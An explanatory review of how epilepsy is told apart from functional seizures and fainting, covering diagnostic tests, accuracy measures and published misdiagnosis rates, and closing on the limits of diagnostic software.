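# Misdiagnosis and diagnostic delay in epilepsy and psychogenic non-epileptic seizures, and what they imply for diagnostic AI

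## Epileptic seizures, functional seizures and how doctors tell them apart

Epilepsy is a brain disease that gives a person a lasting tendency to have epileptic seizures, brief episodes that occur when nerve cells fire abnormally, too much or in step with one another. Functional seizures can look the same to a bystander, and quite often to a doctor, but epileptic brain activity does not cause them. The two conditions require different treatment. Most episodes happen away from a hospital and end before help arrives, so doctors usually have to choose between the diagnoses based on a description.

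### The conditions and their names

*A practical clinical definition of epilepsy* (Fisher, Acevedo and colleagues, 2014) sets out the working definition from the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE), the worldwide body of epilepsy specialists. A person has epilepsy after two unprovoked seizures more than 24 hours apart; after one, if the chance of another within ten years is at least 60%; or if a doctor can identify an epilepsy syndrome, a recognised combination of features such as seizure type, age of onset and test findings. "Unprovoked" excludes seizures set off in an otherwise normal brain by a temporary disturbance such as alcohol withdrawal, fever or concussion. The 60% threshold comes from follow-up studies. After one unprovoked seizure, 40% to 52% of people have another. After two, about 73% have a third within four years (confidence interval 59% to 87%).

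So a single seizure is usually not epilepsy. Single seizures are common, and up to 10% of people have one at some point, according to International Epilepsy Day's *Epilepsy Facts and Figures* (2023). A diagnosis after one seizure is partly a forecast, and there is little data to base it on. Fisher and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which 71% of children with epileptiform discharges (sharp waveforms associated with epilepsy) after a first seizure had another within two years. In a second study, of children with abnormal recordings after a first seizure of no known cause, the figure was 56% at three years. Only the Dutch result is above the threshold.

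The ILAE's current classification, which Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues (2025) set out in *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*, has 21 seizure types. Focal seizures begin in a network on one side of the brain and may leave the person fully conscious. Generalized seizures involve both sides. They include absence seizures, in which a child may just stare for a few seconds, and tonic–clonic seizures, the stiffening and rhythmic jerking that most people picture. Tonic–clonic seizures are the type that doctors most need to tell apart from other causes of collapse with shaking.

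A functional seizure is a sudden episode of impaired awareness, altered perception and reduced control over behaviour, usually at a time of emotional or bodily arousal. Hingray, Popkirov and colleagues (2025) proposed this definition for an ILAE task force in *Functional/dissociative seizures*. Some people lie motionless and others thrash. The person experiences the behaviour as involuntary, which separates a functional seizure from faking. Researchers are still working out the mechanism, and no blood test or scan identifies the condition. Trauma and stress are common in the histories of people with functional seizures, but the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, no longer requires doctors to find a stressor that preceded the first symptoms (Finkelstein, Diamond and colleagues, 2024, *Incidence and prevalence of functional neurological disorder*).

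Functional seizures have also been called hysterical seizures, pseudoseizures, non-epileptic attack disorder, conversion seizures, dissociative seizures and, in much of the recent literature, psychogenic non-epileptic seizures (PNES). Hingray and colleagues object to "psychogenic" because patients hear it as an accusation that the problem is all in their heads, and to "non-epileptic" because it describes the seizures only by what they are not. In interviews they cite with 102 neurology outpatients in Edinburgh, 48% found "hysterical seizures" offensive, and "functional seizures" was among the least offensive labels. Patients and doctors disagree about the name, and patients also disagree among themselves. In a survey of 1,003 neurologists and psychiatrists, "psychogenic" was the favourite prefix, while a group of 39 patients found "non-epileptic attack disorder" the least offensive name.

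The task force chose "functional/dissociative seizures" as a compromise between DSM-5, which lists the condition under functional disorders, and the World Health Organization's classification, which lists it under dissociative ones. Valente and Reilly (2025), in a letter also titled *Functional/dissociative seizures*, welcomed the change but warned that neurologists may use only one of the two terms and psychiatrists only the other. They also noted that an earlier ILAE panel on children had declined to endorse "dissociative" for young patients. The American Academy of Neurology's guideline uses only "functional seizures".

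The other common mimic is syncope, or fainting, a short loss of consciousness that follows a drop in the blood supply to the brain. Standing for too long, pain, the sight of blood or a dangerous heart rhythm can bring it on. People who faint often jerk for a few seconds, which is why bystanders report a seizure. *Understanding the Types of Epilepsy and Nonepileptic Events* (Bertelli, 2026) lists syncope and functional seizures among the most common mimics, along with migraine with aura, transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of blood flow to part of the brain), movement disorders, metabolic disturbances and sleep disorders.

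### How common they are and how doctors treat them

*Global, regional, and national burden of epilepsy, 1990–2021*, from the Global Burden of Disease project, estimates that about 51.7 million people had epilepsy in 2021, or 658 per 100,000. Bertelli gives a prevalence of 5 to 9 per 1,000 for high-income countries.

No figure for functional seizures is as firm. Finkelstein and colleagues reviewed the published counts and found between 0.91 and 19.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers found cases. The lowest figure is from an Irish study that counted only patients whose episodes a hospital had recorded on video and EEG together (an EEG, or electroencephalogram, records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp). The highest is from a Dutch study that drew on family doctors as well as neurologists. The two studies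 of all ages that the reviewers judged least prone to bias, from Norway and the UK, found 3.1 and 4.9. The best study of how many people are living with the condition, again the Norwegian one, found 23.8 per 100,000. A German survey found 2,000, but that figure is doubtful because it relied on people's own reports of symptoms.

If the Norwegian figure is roughly right, epilepsy is about twenty to forty times as common as functional seizures in the population of a rich country. Functional seizures make up a much larger share of cases in specialist care. *Beyond the seizures* (Pretorius, 2025) cites studies that found them in 5% to 10% of outpatients at epilepsy clinics and 20% to 40% of inpatients. The inpatient figure is higher because doctors mainly refer patients for admission when their seizures are puzzling or do not respond to drugs.

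Some people have both conditions, which is called a mixed diagnosis. *Epidemiology of Functional Seizures Among Adults Treated at a University Hospital* (Goleva, Lake and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier estimates that 17% to 22% of people with functional seizures also have epilepsy. A chart review of 460 patients, summarised in Practical Neurology's *Epilepsy Essentials* (2026), graded the evidence for epilepsy. Of those with functional seizures, about 11.5% had epilepsy with a high level of certainty, 62.6% were unlikely to have it, and about a quarter fell in between.

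Doctors first treat epilepsy with anti-seizure medication, which suppresses epileptic seizures. WHO's fact sheet *Epilepsy* (2024) estimates that up to 70% of people with epilepsy could be seizure-free with proper diagnosis and treatment. If seizures persist despite adequate trials of two or more drugs, the epilepsy is considered drug-resistant, and surgeons can sometimes remove the brain tissue where the seizures start.

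Anti-seizure drugs do not treat functional seizures. The American Academy of Neurology's guideline, summarised in *Management of Functional Seizures Practice Guideline Executive Summary* (Tolchin, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), advises doctors not to prescribe them, or benzodiazepines (sedatives that also stop epileptic seizures), unless the patient also has epilepsy or another reason to take them. Patients already taking anti-seizure medication for functional seizures alone should come off it gradually. The main treatment is psychological therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to recognise and change the thoughts, reactions and avoidance that surround the episodes. Practical Neurology describes such therapies as well established and cites three randomised trials in which more patients became free of seizures than under standard care. The guideline panel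 was more cautious. It reviewed 12 studies, none in its top class of evidence, and rated psychological treatment "possibly effective".

Treatment for syncope depends on the cause. Many people need only advice about fluids and triggers, but someone with a dangerously slow heartbeat may need a pacemaker.

### One patient, from collapse to recording

Suppose that a woman of 28 collapses in a supermarket queue, shakes, and comes round in an ambulance with no memory of the event.

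In the emergency department the episode is already over, and the doctors first look for anything that could harm her soon. They check her blood sugar, ask about alcohol and drugs, look for infection or head injury, and record her heart rhythm. These checks can reveal a provoked seizure or a faint caused by a heart problem. If they are all normal, epilepsy, a functional seizure and a simple faint remain possible. If she had still been shaking on arrival, the staff would probably have treated her for status epilepticus, an epileptic seizure that does not stop by itself and can kill. But in two large trials, 8% of patients treated for status epilepticus left hospital with a diagnosis of prolonged functional seizures (Finkelstein and colleagues).

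The neurologist, who may see her weeks later, starts with her history, asking what she felt beforehand, whether it has happened before and, if so, whether it was always the same. Greying vision and nausea after standing for a long time suggest a faint, while a rising sensation in the stomach or sudden déjà vu suggests a focal epileptic seizure. She cannot describe what happened while she was unconscious, so the neurologist also needs a witness, who can say whether she went stiff or limp, how her limbs moved, whether her eyes were open and how quickly she recovered. A frightened stranger may remember little of this. Tolchin and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians ask both patients and witnesses for smartphone videos as well as descriptions.

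The next test is a routine EEG, which typically lasts less than an hour. Since she is unlikely to have an episode in that time, the neurologist looks for epileptiform discharges between episodes. Finding them makes epilepsy more likely, provided that the person reading the EEG has not mistaken a harmless waveform for a discharge. Often the recording shows no discharges, but this does little to rule out epilepsy, because many people with epilepsy have normal EEGs for long stretches.

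Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show a scar, a tumour, an old stroke or a malformation from which seizures might start, but it cannot show that a collapse was a seizure. For example, Fisher and colleagues note that the brain cysts left by neurocysticercosis, a parasitic infection, may be unrelated to any seizure a patient has. A normal scan is equally compatible with epilepsy, functional seizures and fainting.

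She may go home with a provisional diagnosis, and for many patients the investigation stops there. If the episodes continue and the doubt remains, the neurologist can refer her for video-EEG monitoring. She stays in hospital, usually for some days, with electrodes on her scalp and a camera pointed at her bed, while staff wait for one of her typical episodes. They may reduce her medication to make an epileptic seizure more likely. If the EEG shows a seizure discharge as she shakes, the episode is epileptic. If her brain rhythms stay normal while she is unresponsive and convulsing, and her behaviour fits, it is functional. In a faint, the EEG slows and flattens as the blood supply falls. Some epileptic seizures leave no clear trace on scalp electrodes, and the method has other limits, but it is the standard against which doctors judge other methods. Access can be limited, and the American guideline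 says only that clinicians "may" obtain video-EEG of all typical episodes, where feasible.

### Why no single sign settles the matter

Without a recorded episode, doctors rely on signs that a witness or a phone camera might catch, traditionally a bitten tongue. The screening pathway used in *Functional/dissociative seizures in a single women's rehabilitation center in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia*, a report of six cases from a setting with no video-EEG, lists tongue biting among the features that strongly suggest epilepsy. But many epileptic seizures involve no convulsion and do not injure the tongue, and anyone who falls hard in a faint or a functional seizure can bite it.

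Duration is more informative, but what it suggests depends on which diagnoses are being compared. *Differential Semiology in Video-EEG Monitoring* (Pejanovic-Skobic, Krtalic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the recordings of 43 patients at a hospital in Mostar, Bosnia and Herzegovina. Episodes lasted more than two minutes in 10 of the 14 patients with functional seizures and in 3 of the 29 with epileptic ones. A long episode therefore favours a functional seizure over an epileptic one. When the alternative is a faint, however, unconsciousness for more than five minutes is more typical of a seizure, according to the clinical reference service Epocrates.

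Eye closure was the most telling sign in the Mostar recordings. People usually have their eyes open during an epileptic convulsion, whereas many people having a functional seizure keep them shut and resist attempts to open them. Pejanovic-Skobic and colleagues saw this resistance in 11 of the 14 patients with functional seizures and in only one of the 29 with epileptic seizures. However, the clinicians who assigned the diagnoses had watched the same videos, so the sign may have influenced the diagnosis it seems to predict. Bystanders are also unlikely to have tested for it. The study concluded that combinations of signs work better than any single sign, which is plausible, but the published counts cover each sign only on its own.

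Relying on such signs is especially risky with frontal lobe seizures, which can look bizarre. According to Practical Neurology, doctors who give too much weight to reports of forced eye closure, side-to-side head shaking or pelvic thrusting may miss epilepsy in these patients.

### Measuring how good a sign or test is

The eye-closure counts can also be used to define the usual measures of accuracy. Here a "positive" result means the patient resisted eye opening, and the condition to detect is functional seizures.

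| | Functional seizures | Epileptic seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted eye opening | 11 | 1 |
| Did not resist | 3 | 28 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive (11 of 14, or 79%). Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative (28 of 29, or 97%). The two figures would swap if the condition to detect were epilepsy and the sign were the absence of resistance. A doctor seeing a patient needs to know how likely a test result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (11 of 12, or 92%), and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct (28 of 31, or 90%).

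Predictive values change with the case mix, meaning the proportions of different patients a clinic sees. A third of the Mostar patients had functional seizures. Suppose instead that only 50 of 1,000 outpatients had functional seizures, the rest had epilepsy, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. About 39 of the 50 would show the sign, but so would about 33 of the other 950, and the positive predictive value would drop from 92% to roughly 55%. Small samples also make these estimates uncertain. If one more epileptic patient in Mostar had resisted eye opening, the same calculation would give about 37%.

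Many tests produce a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to pick a cut-off. For example, if seizures longer than a cut-off are classed as functional, a cut-off of one minute would catch more functional seizures than two minutes but would also misclassify more epileptic ones. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect separation. It doesn't show which cut-off to use or reflect how common the condition is among the people tested.

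## What counts as a misdiagnosis and how often epilepsy is misdiagnosed

Researchers can measure the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis as they would that of a sign such as resisted eye opening, provided that someone later establishes what the patient had. In most studies of misdiagnosis, researchers start with people diagnosed with epilepsy and calculate the share who turn out not to have it. This share is one minus the positive predictive value of the diagnosis. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of people without epilepsy whom doctors diagnose with it.

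The share of seizure diagnoses that are wrong can differ a good deal from the false-positive rate, which is the share of people without seizures who are diagnosed with them. For *The importance of acknowledging diagnostic uncertainty in patients with new-onset paroxysmal spells*, El Halabi, Dirani and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,880 people in Lebanon with suspected new seizures. From descriptions alone, two specialists agreed that 1,321 of them had definitely had an epileptic seizure and that 304 had definitely had something else. Six of the 1,321 seizure diagnoses, or 0.5%, later proved wrong. Those six people were among the 310 who had not had a seizure, so the false-positive rate was 1.9%. Published misdiagnosis rates for epilepsy are nearly always calculated as a share of diagnosed patients, so they change with the case mix, as any predictive value does.

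### Which errors count

A false-positive diagnosis is a diagnosis of epilepsy in someone who does not have it. Missed epilepsy is epilepsy that doctors have not diagnosed or have diagnosed as something else, such as fainting, night terrors or functional seizures.

Provoked seizures are harder to classify. A man who convulses during alcohol withdrawal has had a real epileptic seizure, but if his doctor diagnoses epilepsy, that is a false positive, even though the doctor correctly recognised the seizure. Provoked seizures are common. Chadwick and Smith (2002), in *The misdiagnosis of epilepsy*, cite a study from Rochester, Minnesota, in which an acute disturbance of the body or brain explained 40% of new seizures.

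A doctor who mistakes focal epilepsy for generalized epilepsy may prescribe the wrong drug, but the diagnosis is not a false positive, because the patient does have epilepsy. If a patient has both epilepsy and psychogenic non-epileptic seizures and the doctors know only about the epilepsy, the diagnosis is incomplete, but it is not a false positive either.

A doctor who refers a child to a specialist with suspected seizures has not yet made a diagnosis, so it would be unfair to count the referral as a misdiagnosis if the child turns out not to have seizures. According to *Benign Movement Disorders Mimicking Seizures in Children*, nearly one in four children referred with suspected seizures had breath-holding spells or other harmless events.

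Doctors can also say they do not know yet. El Halabi and colleagues told their two specialists to commit to a diagnosis only if they were at least 80% confident, and 255 of the 1,880 patients (13.6%) were classed as uncertain because one or both specialists did not commit. Of the 243 whom the team could follow up, 107 turned out to have had seizures, 82 had had something else, and 54 never received a firm diagnosis.

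The specialists also had to guess a diagnosis for the patients they were uncertain about. Of the 189 uncertain patients who eventually got a firm diagnosis, one specialist had guessed wrong for 60 (32%) and the other for 72 (38%). When they could leave a case undiagnosed, only 6 of their 1,625 agreed diagnoses were wrong. Including the forced guesses would have raised the error rate from 0.4% to about 4%. The 0.4% may be too low, though, because the study centre itself decided the final diagnoses, and doctors have little reason to revise the first diagnosis if a patient never has another episode.

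*The importance of acknowledging clinical uncertainty* (2005), a British study, had already tried the same approach in ordinary practice at a district hospital. It followed 684 children with new episodes, 90 of whom doctors at first left unclassified as possible epilepsy. On review, 31 of these had epilepsy, 27 had non-epileptic events, and 29 remained unclear. Which cases counted as uncertain depended on who was judging. When outside neurologists reviewed a random sample, one agreed with every classification and another was uncertain about 20% of the cases.

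A study that has no such category must put each doubtful patient somewhere, and its misdiagnosis rate depends partly on where.

### What the main studies found

*Frequency of a false positive diagnosis of epilepsy* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough collection of results, covering 27 studies found by searching five databases up to November 2015. The share of epilepsy diagnoses that were wrong ranged from 2% to 71%. The 2% figure comes from McCluggage and colleagues (1984), who checked the notes and histories of 247 people at nine general practices in Northern Ireland. The 71% figure comes from Edfors and colleagues (2008) in Copenhagen, who studied 120 people sent by an epilepsy unit for a tilt-table test, in which staff tip patients upright to see whether they faint.

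Scheepers and colleagues (1998) came closer to measuring the misdiagnosis rate among ordinary patients diagnosed with epilepsy. They reassessed 214 people from general practices in Cheshire, using the history, the response to medication, EEG and sometimes MRI or a tilt test, and concluded that 49 (23%) did not have epilepsy. Leach and colleagues (2005) found a lower rate, 16%, among 275 patients at general practices around Wrexham. They excluded 357 people who already attended the local epilepsy clinic. If that clinic had corrected some of its patients' diagnoses, the rate for the whole area would be lower still.

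Two studies of patients referred to neurologists found similar rates of misdiagnosis. Smith, Defalla and Chadwick (1999) reported on 184 consecutive patients sent to one consultant in Liverpool, who relied mainly on what patients and eyewitnesses described. He judged that 46 (25%) had been misdiagnosed, although Xu and colleagues give the figure as 26.1%. Only 12 of the 46 had been referred with supposedly drug-resistant epilepsy, so the mistakes were not confined to the most difficult patients. In Halifax, Nova Scotia, Josephson and colleagues (2007) found 300 wrong diagnoses among 1,506 adults (20%).

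The best-known case of misdiagnosis is that of Andrew Holton, a consultant paediatrician at Leicester Royal Infirmary who diagnosed epilepsy in 1,948 children between 1990 and 2001. Chadwick and Smith describe an early review of 214 of these children, in which just over a third were judged not to have epilepsy. The final inquiry in 2003 "changed or recategorised" the diagnoses of 618 of the 1,948 children, or 32%, according to The Independent's *Doctor's 32% error rate 'not unusual', says inquiry*. Birmingham Post's *Suspended doctor can continue practice* adds that the number later rose as doctors re-diagnosed more children. "Recategorised" could include some children with another type of epilepsy, so the 618 may not all be false-positive diagnoses, though later papers treat them that way.

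The head of the inquiry called the error rate "not unusual", and The Independent compared it with rates of 39% in Copenhagen and 38% in Sarajevo. The Danish comparison is probably misleading. The 39% matches the result of *The misdiagnosis of epilepsy in children admitted to a tertiary epilepsy centre* (Uldall, Alving and colleagues, 2006), which reviewed 223 children at Denmark's only specialist epilepsy hospital. Doctors had sent them there because their episodes were doubtful or hard to treat or classify, whereas the Leicester figure covers every child whom one paediatrician, Holton, had diagnosed. If his error rate among all his patients was close to the Danish rate among difficult ones, his practice was a good deal worse than the comparison suggests.

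The Danish study is still one of the most informative, because it separated referrals by how sure the referring doctor had been. Of the 39 children whose doctors had expressed doubt about the epilepsy, 32 (82%) did not have it, and neither did 55 (30%) of the 184 whose doctors had expressed no doubt. Nurses, teachers and doctors observed the children during stays that averaged three weeks, and 62% of the children had intensive EEG monitoring. More than half of the 87 without epilepsy had staring episodes, often alongside an intellectual disability.

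A Dutch study by Stroink and colleagues (2003) is at the low end of the range for children. A panel of three experienced paediatric neurologists made the first diagnoses, and after two years of follow-up they had changed 19 of 412, or 4.6%.

| Study | Setting and people reviewed | How reviewers decided | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCluggage 1984 | 247 patients at nine general practices, Northern Ireland | Medical notes and history | 5 (2%) |
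| Leach 2005 | 275 patients at general practices, Wrexham, excluding those at the epilepsy clinic | History, past tests and treatment | 45 (16%) |
| Scheepers 1998 | 214 patients at general practices, Cheshire | History, EEG, sometimes MRI or tilt test | 49 (23%) |
| Smith 1999 | 184 referrals to one neurologist, Liverpool | Patient and eyewitness accounts | 46 (25%) |
| Josephson 2007 | 1,506 adults at a clinic in Halifax, Canada | Assessment by a neurologist who mainly treats epilepsy | 300 (20%) |
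| Stroink 2003 | 412 children, Netherlands | Specialist panel, two-year follow-up | 19 (4.6%) |
| Leicester inquiry 2003 | 1,948 children diagnosed by one paediatrician | Outside review of his patients | 618 (32%) "changed or recategorised" |
| Uldall and colleagues | 223 children at a specialist hospital, Denmark | Admission of about three weeks, EEG monitoring for 62% | 87 (39%), or 30% where the referrer had no doubt |
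| Edfors 2008 | 120 people sent for tilt testing, Copenhagen | Tilt-table test | 85 (71%) |
| El Halabi and colleagues | 1,321 people with definite new seizures according to two specialists, Lebanon | EEG, MRI and years of follow-up | 6 (0.5%) |

All the studies in the review by Xu and colleagues come from developed countries. A newer study, summarised in NEJM Clinician, enrolled nearly 450 children in India who were referred to a specialist clinic by various centres that had diagnosed epilepsy by clinical assessment. The researchers measured how often the referring centres had been wrong. They also tested a ten-item symptom questionnaire against a paediatric neurologist's opinion, to see whether non-specialists could use it to avoid such errors.

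### Why the published ranges are so wide

Most of the spread from 2% to 71% comes from the choice of patients. Five of the studies that Xu and colleagues identified were done at centres for tilt testing or implanted heart monitors, and they reported misdiagnosis rates from 13% to 71%. Doctors send people to such centres because they suspect fainting, so one would expect many of these patients to have been wrongly diagnosed with epilepsy. A Turkish study that found a rate of 54% was designed to study "pseudo-refractory" epilepsy, which only appears to resist drugs. Selection does not explain the whole spread, because the four population-based studies still range from 2% to 23%.

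The studies also used different methods. A reviewer who has only the medical notes will tend to repeat the diagnosis in them, which may help explain the 2% in Northern Ireland. In nine studies, researchers kept the epilepsy diagnosis for some people simply because no episode occurred during observation, which lowers the rate. Including patients whose doctors already had doubts raises it. Xu and colleagues could confirm in only seven studies that someone with expertise in epilepsy made the final diagnosis, and only seven studies used video-EEG. Some samples were also very small. An American study reported 8 wrong diagnoses among 17 patients, or 47%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 69%.

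Together, the 26 studies with usable totals found 1,249 wrong diagnoses among 6,912 people, or 18%. Xu and colleagues were right not to offer this as an average, because no clinic sees that mixture of British general practice patients, Danish children and people having tilt-table tests, and the Halifax clinic alone supplies 22% of the total.

Chowdhury, Nashef and Elwes (2008), in *Misdiagnosis in epilepsy*, gave a much narrower range, 4.6% to 30%, for studies "in various settings". The lower end matches the result for the Dutch children, whose first diagnosis came from a specialist panel, and the upper end is typical of specialist centres. Their review did not search the literature systematically, and higher results had already been published, including the 39% from Denmark and 42% from Manchester, where Zaidi and colleagues (2000) ran heart and tilt tests on 74 people diagnosed with epilepsy.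 The range is therefore narrower because of which studies the review included, not because the evidence had become more consistent.

The risk of misdiagnosis also depends on the first doctor's skill, but less than one might hope. Alsaadi and colleagues (2004) studied 113 patients in a Californian monitoring unit whose initial diagnosis came from a neurologist specialising in epilepsy. Video-EEG overturned about 19% of those diagnoses. These patients' seizures had warranted admission, whereas specialists in Lebanon could set aside every case they found doubtful, so the result does not contradict the 0.5% found there.

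### Where "20 to 30%" comes from

The figure doctors and researchers repeat most often is that 20% to 30% of people diagnosed with epilepsy do not have it. In the teaching chapter *Non-epileptic paroxysmal neurological and cardiac events*, Rugg-Gunn (2015) says that misdiagnosis possibly affects up to 20–30% of adults diagnosed with epilepsy. *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes* gives the same range for misdiagnosis "in general practice and outpatient clinics".

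Other papers give almost the same numbers for different groups of patients. Goleva and colleagues write that 20% to 30% of patients referred to epilepsy monitoring units have functional seizures. Winesett and Benbadis (2008), in *Which Electroencephalogram Patterns Are Commonly Misread as Epileptiform?*, report that 30% of adults referred to specialist centres for "intractable" epilepsy have non-epileptic events, mostly psychogenic ones. A 2026 paper, *Semiological differences of functional seizures between pediatrics and adults*, reports functional seizures in 20% to 40% of adults in monitoring units with supposedly drug-resistant epilepsy, and in 10% to 23% of children. *Syncope and Epilepsy coexist in ‘possible’ and ‘drug-resistant’ epilepsy* gives the same 20% to 40% range for everyone with an epilepsy diagnosis.

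So the same figure is used for two different quantities. One is the proportion of people with an epilepsy diagnosis who do not have epilepsy, for whatever reason. The Cheshire, Liverpool and Halifax studies support a figure of 20% to 25% in their own settings. The other is the proportion of patients at specialist centres who have functional seizures. It leaves out people who only faint, and includes people who have both functional seizures and epilepsy. It can also include patients without an epilepsy diagnosis whose doctors referred them to confirm suspected functional seizures.

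An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that 10,000 people in a region have a diagnosis of epilepsy and 1,000 of them do not have the disease, a misdiagnosis rate of 10%. The region's monitoring unit admits 200 people a year, 160 with an epilepsy diagnosis and 40 with suspected functional seizures.

| Diagnosis after monitoring | Arrived with an epilepsy diagnosis | Arrived with suspected functional seizures |
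|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy only | 122 | 10 |
| Functional seizures only | 30 | 24 |
| Both | 6 | 0 |
| Fainting or another condition | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 160 | 40 |

Sixty of the 200 patients (30%) have functional seizures. Of the 160 who arrived with an epilepsy diagnosis, 32 (20%) do not have epilepsy. The unit's counts are accurate, but quoting its 30% as the region's misdiagnosis rate would overstate that rate threefold.

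At the Danish hospital, by contrast, 39% of the 223 children did not have epilepsy, but only 12 (5%) had psychogenic seizures, three of whom also had epilepsy. Uldall and colleagues defined psychogenic seizures strictly, which kept that number low. Most of the wrongly diagnosed children had stared, fainted, moved oddly in their sleep or done something else that an adult mistook for a seizure.

Among adults, too, the condition most often mistaken for epilepsy depends on the setting. *The differential diagnosis of epilepsy* (2009) reports that psychogenic attacks are by far the most common one at referral centres, but that syncope is probably more common among outpatients. Xu and colleagues could identify the real condition of 906 misdiagnosed people. Of these, 475 had syncope and 314 had psychogenic events, though the tilt-test centres in the review inflate the syncope figure.

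### Epilepsy that doctors miss

Researchers have counted the opposite error much less often. *Clinical characteristics and diagnoses of 1213 children*, a study of a first seizure clinic, describes both false-positive and missed diagnoses as common in children, but most of the available numbers are small or indirect.

The clearest evidence on epilepsy misdiagnosed as functional seizures comes from a monitoring unit in England. Dudley, Marquez and colleagues (2024), in *Functional seizures and their mimics*, reviewed 444 recordings that captured patients' typical episodes. In 21 cases (4.7%), the diagnosis changed from functional seizures to epilepsy or another brain disorder. Because the recordings include those of people referred with epilepsy, the share of functional diagnoses that proved wrong must be higher than 4.7%. It would be about 9% if half of the patients had arrived with that diagnosis.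 However, Dudley and colleagues warn that their unit sees unusually complex patients, which may raise the error rate above that of ordinary clinics.

Eight of the 21 patients had frontal lobe seizures, which doctors had called functional because of the strange movements and lack of EEG changes. Ten, including many of those eight, had episodes that began in sleep. Five had a brief, subtle epileptic seizure followed by longer and more dramatic functional behaviour, and witnesses had noticed only the functional behaviour. Two did have functional seizures, but also had an old diagnosis of epilepsy that nobody had taken seriously. When staff withdrew their medication, they had epileptic seizures as well.

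A psychiatric history can also lead doctors to doubt that a patient has epilepsy. Kirmani (2013), in *Importance of Video-EEG Monitoring in the Diagnosis of Epilepsy*, describes a 33-year-old woman who had had convulsions since she was 13, along with depression, anxiety and an abusive childhood. Her EEGs were normal, and emergency staff sometimes delayed treatment because they suspected "pseudoseizures". Her first admission for monitoring captured no episode. During the second, nearly two decades after her first attack, she had a two-minute convulsion with the discharges of generalized epilepsy. The diagnostic error in her case is hard to classify because doctors had prescribed anti-seizure drugs for much of that time while doubting that she had epilepsy.

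Even video-EEG can lead to a misdiagnosis if it records too little. *Identifying Myoclonic Epilepsy Misdiagnosed as Psychogenic Nonepileptic Seizures* (Ahmed and Patil, 2024) describes a 24-year-old woman whose first monitoring showed no epileptiform activity. Her doctors provisionally diagnosed functional seizures, but repeat EEGs showed generalized discharges, and her seizures became much less frequent on valproate, an anti-seizure drug.

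Other physical illnesses can also be labelled functional. One of the 21 patients in the English unit probably had paroxysmal kinesigenic dyskinesia, a rare disorder in which sudden movement triggers brief twisting or jerking. Hohler (2026) describes 17 adults with seizure-like movements and negative EEGs who had received a functional diagnosis. All had features of orthostatic hypotension, a fall in blood pressure on standing, and 10 improved after drug treatment mainly for that condition. The study had no comparison group, and low blood pressure alone does not rule out functional movements. It also included only patients whom the researcher already considered misdiagnosed, so it cannot provide a rate of misdiagnosis.

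*Functional neurological disorder and multiple sclerosis* estimates that 1% to 4% of diagnoses of functional neurological disorders, which include functional weakness and tremor as well as seizures, are wrong. Walzl, Carson and Stone (2019), in *The misdiagnosis of functional disorders as other neurological conditions*, also note that follow-up studies rarely find another neurological condition that explains the original symptoms better. This is fairly good evidence that doctors do not often mistake neurological disease for a functional disorder. But these studies usually detect an error only if another doctor has reopened the case, which a patient with a functional label may find hard to arrange.

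Children's epilepsy can go unrecognised for other reasons. In *Management of a First Non-febrile Convulsive Seizure in the Pediatric Emergency Department*, doctors at a French hospital first classed 64 children's episodes as non-epileptic and later changed two of those diagnoses (3.1%) to epileptic seizures. Subtle seizure types are much harder to recognise. In *Late-onset epileptic spasms*, doctors had recognised the spasms at presentation in only 15 (24%) of 62 children who had brief, clustered spasms that began after their first birthday. In interviews for *The cycle of uncertainty* with the families of 23 children with epilepsy, parents of seven recalled an earlier wrong diagnosis, including night terrors, a nervous tic and a vitamin deficiency. These last two studies began with children who had epilepsy and looked back, so they estimate how often doctors miss epilepsy, whereas the French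 figure shows how often a non-epileptic diagnosis is wrong.

Missed epilepsy is hard to count because there is no list of people to check. Researchers looking for false-positive diagnoses can recall everyone who is registered at a clinic or takes anti-seizure drugs. People with missed epilepsy are scattered among those diagnosed with fainting, panic, sleep disorders and functional seizures, and some have never seen a doctor. *Assistive Artificial Intelligence in Epilepsy and Its Impact on Epilepsy Care* describes underdiagnosis as a major problem in poorer countries, where neurologists and monitoring equipment are scarce. Doctors also have less reason to reconsider a diagnosis when epilepsy has been missed. They question an epilepsy diagnosis when seizures continue despite several drugs, but continuing episodes are unsurprising in someone diagnosed with functional seizures.

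Evidence from scandals is also one-sided. The Leicester inquiry reviewed children diagnosed with epilepsy and had no reason to look for children whom the same doctor had wrongly reassured. More than 3,500 patients of one neurologist were later recalled in Belfast, and Epilepsy Action's *‘Significant failures’ by former Belfast neurologist* reports that about one in five had been misdiagnosed. That figure covers all neurological conditions, so it can't show how often epilepsy was wrongly diagnosed or missed.

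El Halabi and colleagues measured both errors in the same patients, which few studies do. When their specialists had to guess about uncertain cases, they wrongly diagnosed a seizure in 17% to 18% of guesses and wrongly ruled one out in 14% to 21%. On difficult new cases, at least, experienced doctors seem about as likely to miss a seizure as to diagnose one wrongly.

### How many errors a tool could remove

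Papers on diagnostic software often cite a misdiagnosis rate to justify their work. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* opens with a rate of about 20%. *Neuronal avalanches in temporal lobe epilepsy as a noninvasive diagnostic tool*, which proposes a method that could run automatically on five minutes of resting EEG, gives 20% to 40%. These rates are good evidence that misdiagnosis is common in some settings, but they do not measure how many errors software could have prevented.

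One reason is that the reviewers usually knew more than the doctor who made the first diagnosis. The Danish team watched children for weeks. In Lebanon, the initial EEG and MRI were enough to diagnose 123 of the 189 uncertain cases that were eventually resolved, but the other 66 needed an average of a year of follow-up. A tool that read only the first description of an episode might guess better than the two specialists did, but some of the information used to make the final diagnosis did not exist yet.

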